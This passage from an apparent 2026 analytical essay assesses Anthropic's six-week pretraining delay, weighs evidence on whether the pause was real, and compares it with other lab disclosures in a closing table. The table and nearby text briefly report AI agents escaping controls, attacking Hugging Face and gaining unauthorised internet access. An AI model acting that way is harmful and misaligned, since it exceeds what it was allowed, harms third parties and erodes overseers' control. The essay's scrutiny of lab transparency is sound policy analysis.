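On 30 November, the day it published the lattice papers, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training the next generation. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

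Anthropic planned to use the training delay to protect its model files better and move staff to safety work, more than 100 of them according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. It had also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Amodei said the delay would continue past January if progress on safety was not satisfactory, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

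A six-week delay may be a larger sacrifice than it would have been a year earlier. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year before. If the delay held up all such progress, the company would lose as much as it would have in twelve weeks at the old pace. It probably lost less, because it could keep improving the models it had already pretrained.

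This is also the main reason to doubt that the delay was a real pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts, so they cannot check either date.

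The blog also gives a reason to believe that something did change. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had already reported that it recently delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model files. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so the prospectus is better evidence than a blog post by the chief executive. Investors could also read about the delay five weeks before Amodei presented it to a wider audience as part of his case for regulation.

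Anthropic kept releasing other products. According to Tech Trenches, the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes the company pausing the general release of new advanced models while continuing to update existing ones. So Anthropic delayed a future training run and some launches, but customers could still buy improved models.

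The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This doesn't prove that the essay caused the rise or that the delay cost the company nothing, because index funds had to buy the stock at the close of trading. But it is evidence that a short, voluntary delay doesn't necessarily frighten shareholders.

Rivals responded with proposals. Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, calling for limits on how far AI should surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen list no matching delay among the responses, although OpenAI had already paused in September.

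In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the six-week delay is a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. On this view, six weeks can improve the security of the model files but isn't enough to work out how to control a superhuman system.

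### What the cases cannot show

These cases have no comparison group, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in February, or if it had both restricted the release and stopped training. If attackers caused little damage that spring, the restricted release may have worked, or the attackers may have been slow to use such tools anyway. The disclosures also overlapped. Amodei's call for slower development followed both the attack on Hugging Face and months of faster progress at his own company.

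Many of the facts come from the companies with the most to gain or lose from them. Ball points out that Amodei wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from Anthropic's reports. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is better evidence because METR did not run the agents. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could provide more evidence like this, but Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given them the full access that employees have.

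A developer that disclosed only the findings that made it look careful could have a public record much like the ones described here. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim and about the debate over unreleased models from anonymous employees. Both companies may have disclosed everything important since then, but outsiders have no way to check.

In this small group of cases, OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents in which its models had escaped controls, while capabilities found in testing more often led to a restricted release. Incidents may be more persuasive than test results, or companies may just find it harder to continue once the news is public. The table compares the cases.

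| Case | Who learned of it, and when | What they could do | What the developer stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The public, in February | Study the smaller versions | Release of the full model, for nine months | Outsiders published a copy after six months; OpenAI kept training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected companies and the public, on 7 April | Repair their own software | General release, until June | Defenders got a head start; work on the next generation continued |
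| Attack on Hugging Face | The public, from the victim, on 16 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | Secure their own systems, but not stop the agents | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest run, until 28 August | Outside investigations, a Senate inquiry and a rival's call to slow down |
| Astra's "Critical" rating | The public, as a possibility on 7 August and as a fact on 1 September | Ask questions, but not block release under any US AI law | Internal work that fell short of new controls; wide access to full cyber skills | A limited release from 3 September |
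| Unauthorised internet access | The public, by 25 September, within five days | Very little | Most work on its most capable models | OpenAI shelved a release planned for October |
| Medicare portal | Australia, on 10 September; OpenAI knew in August | Secure the portal | No known pause | Australia heard at least ten days after OpenAI did |
| Lattice cryptography | Cryptographers and the US government, on 16 November; the public, on 30 November | Check the attack and plan better standards | Nothing | Independent advice to diversify; complaints about needless alarm |
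| OpenAI's training figures | The public and rivals, on 22 November | Agree on common limits | Nothing | Praise for openness, but no agreed limit |
| Fears about unreleased models | The public, from employees, on 24 November | Press for hearings and laws | Nothing new that day | Lawmakers demanded action; Amodei confirmed part of the story |
| Anthropic's training delay | Investors, on 26 October; a wider public, on 30 November | Very little, and they could not check the dates | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Rivals made proposals but did not match the delay |
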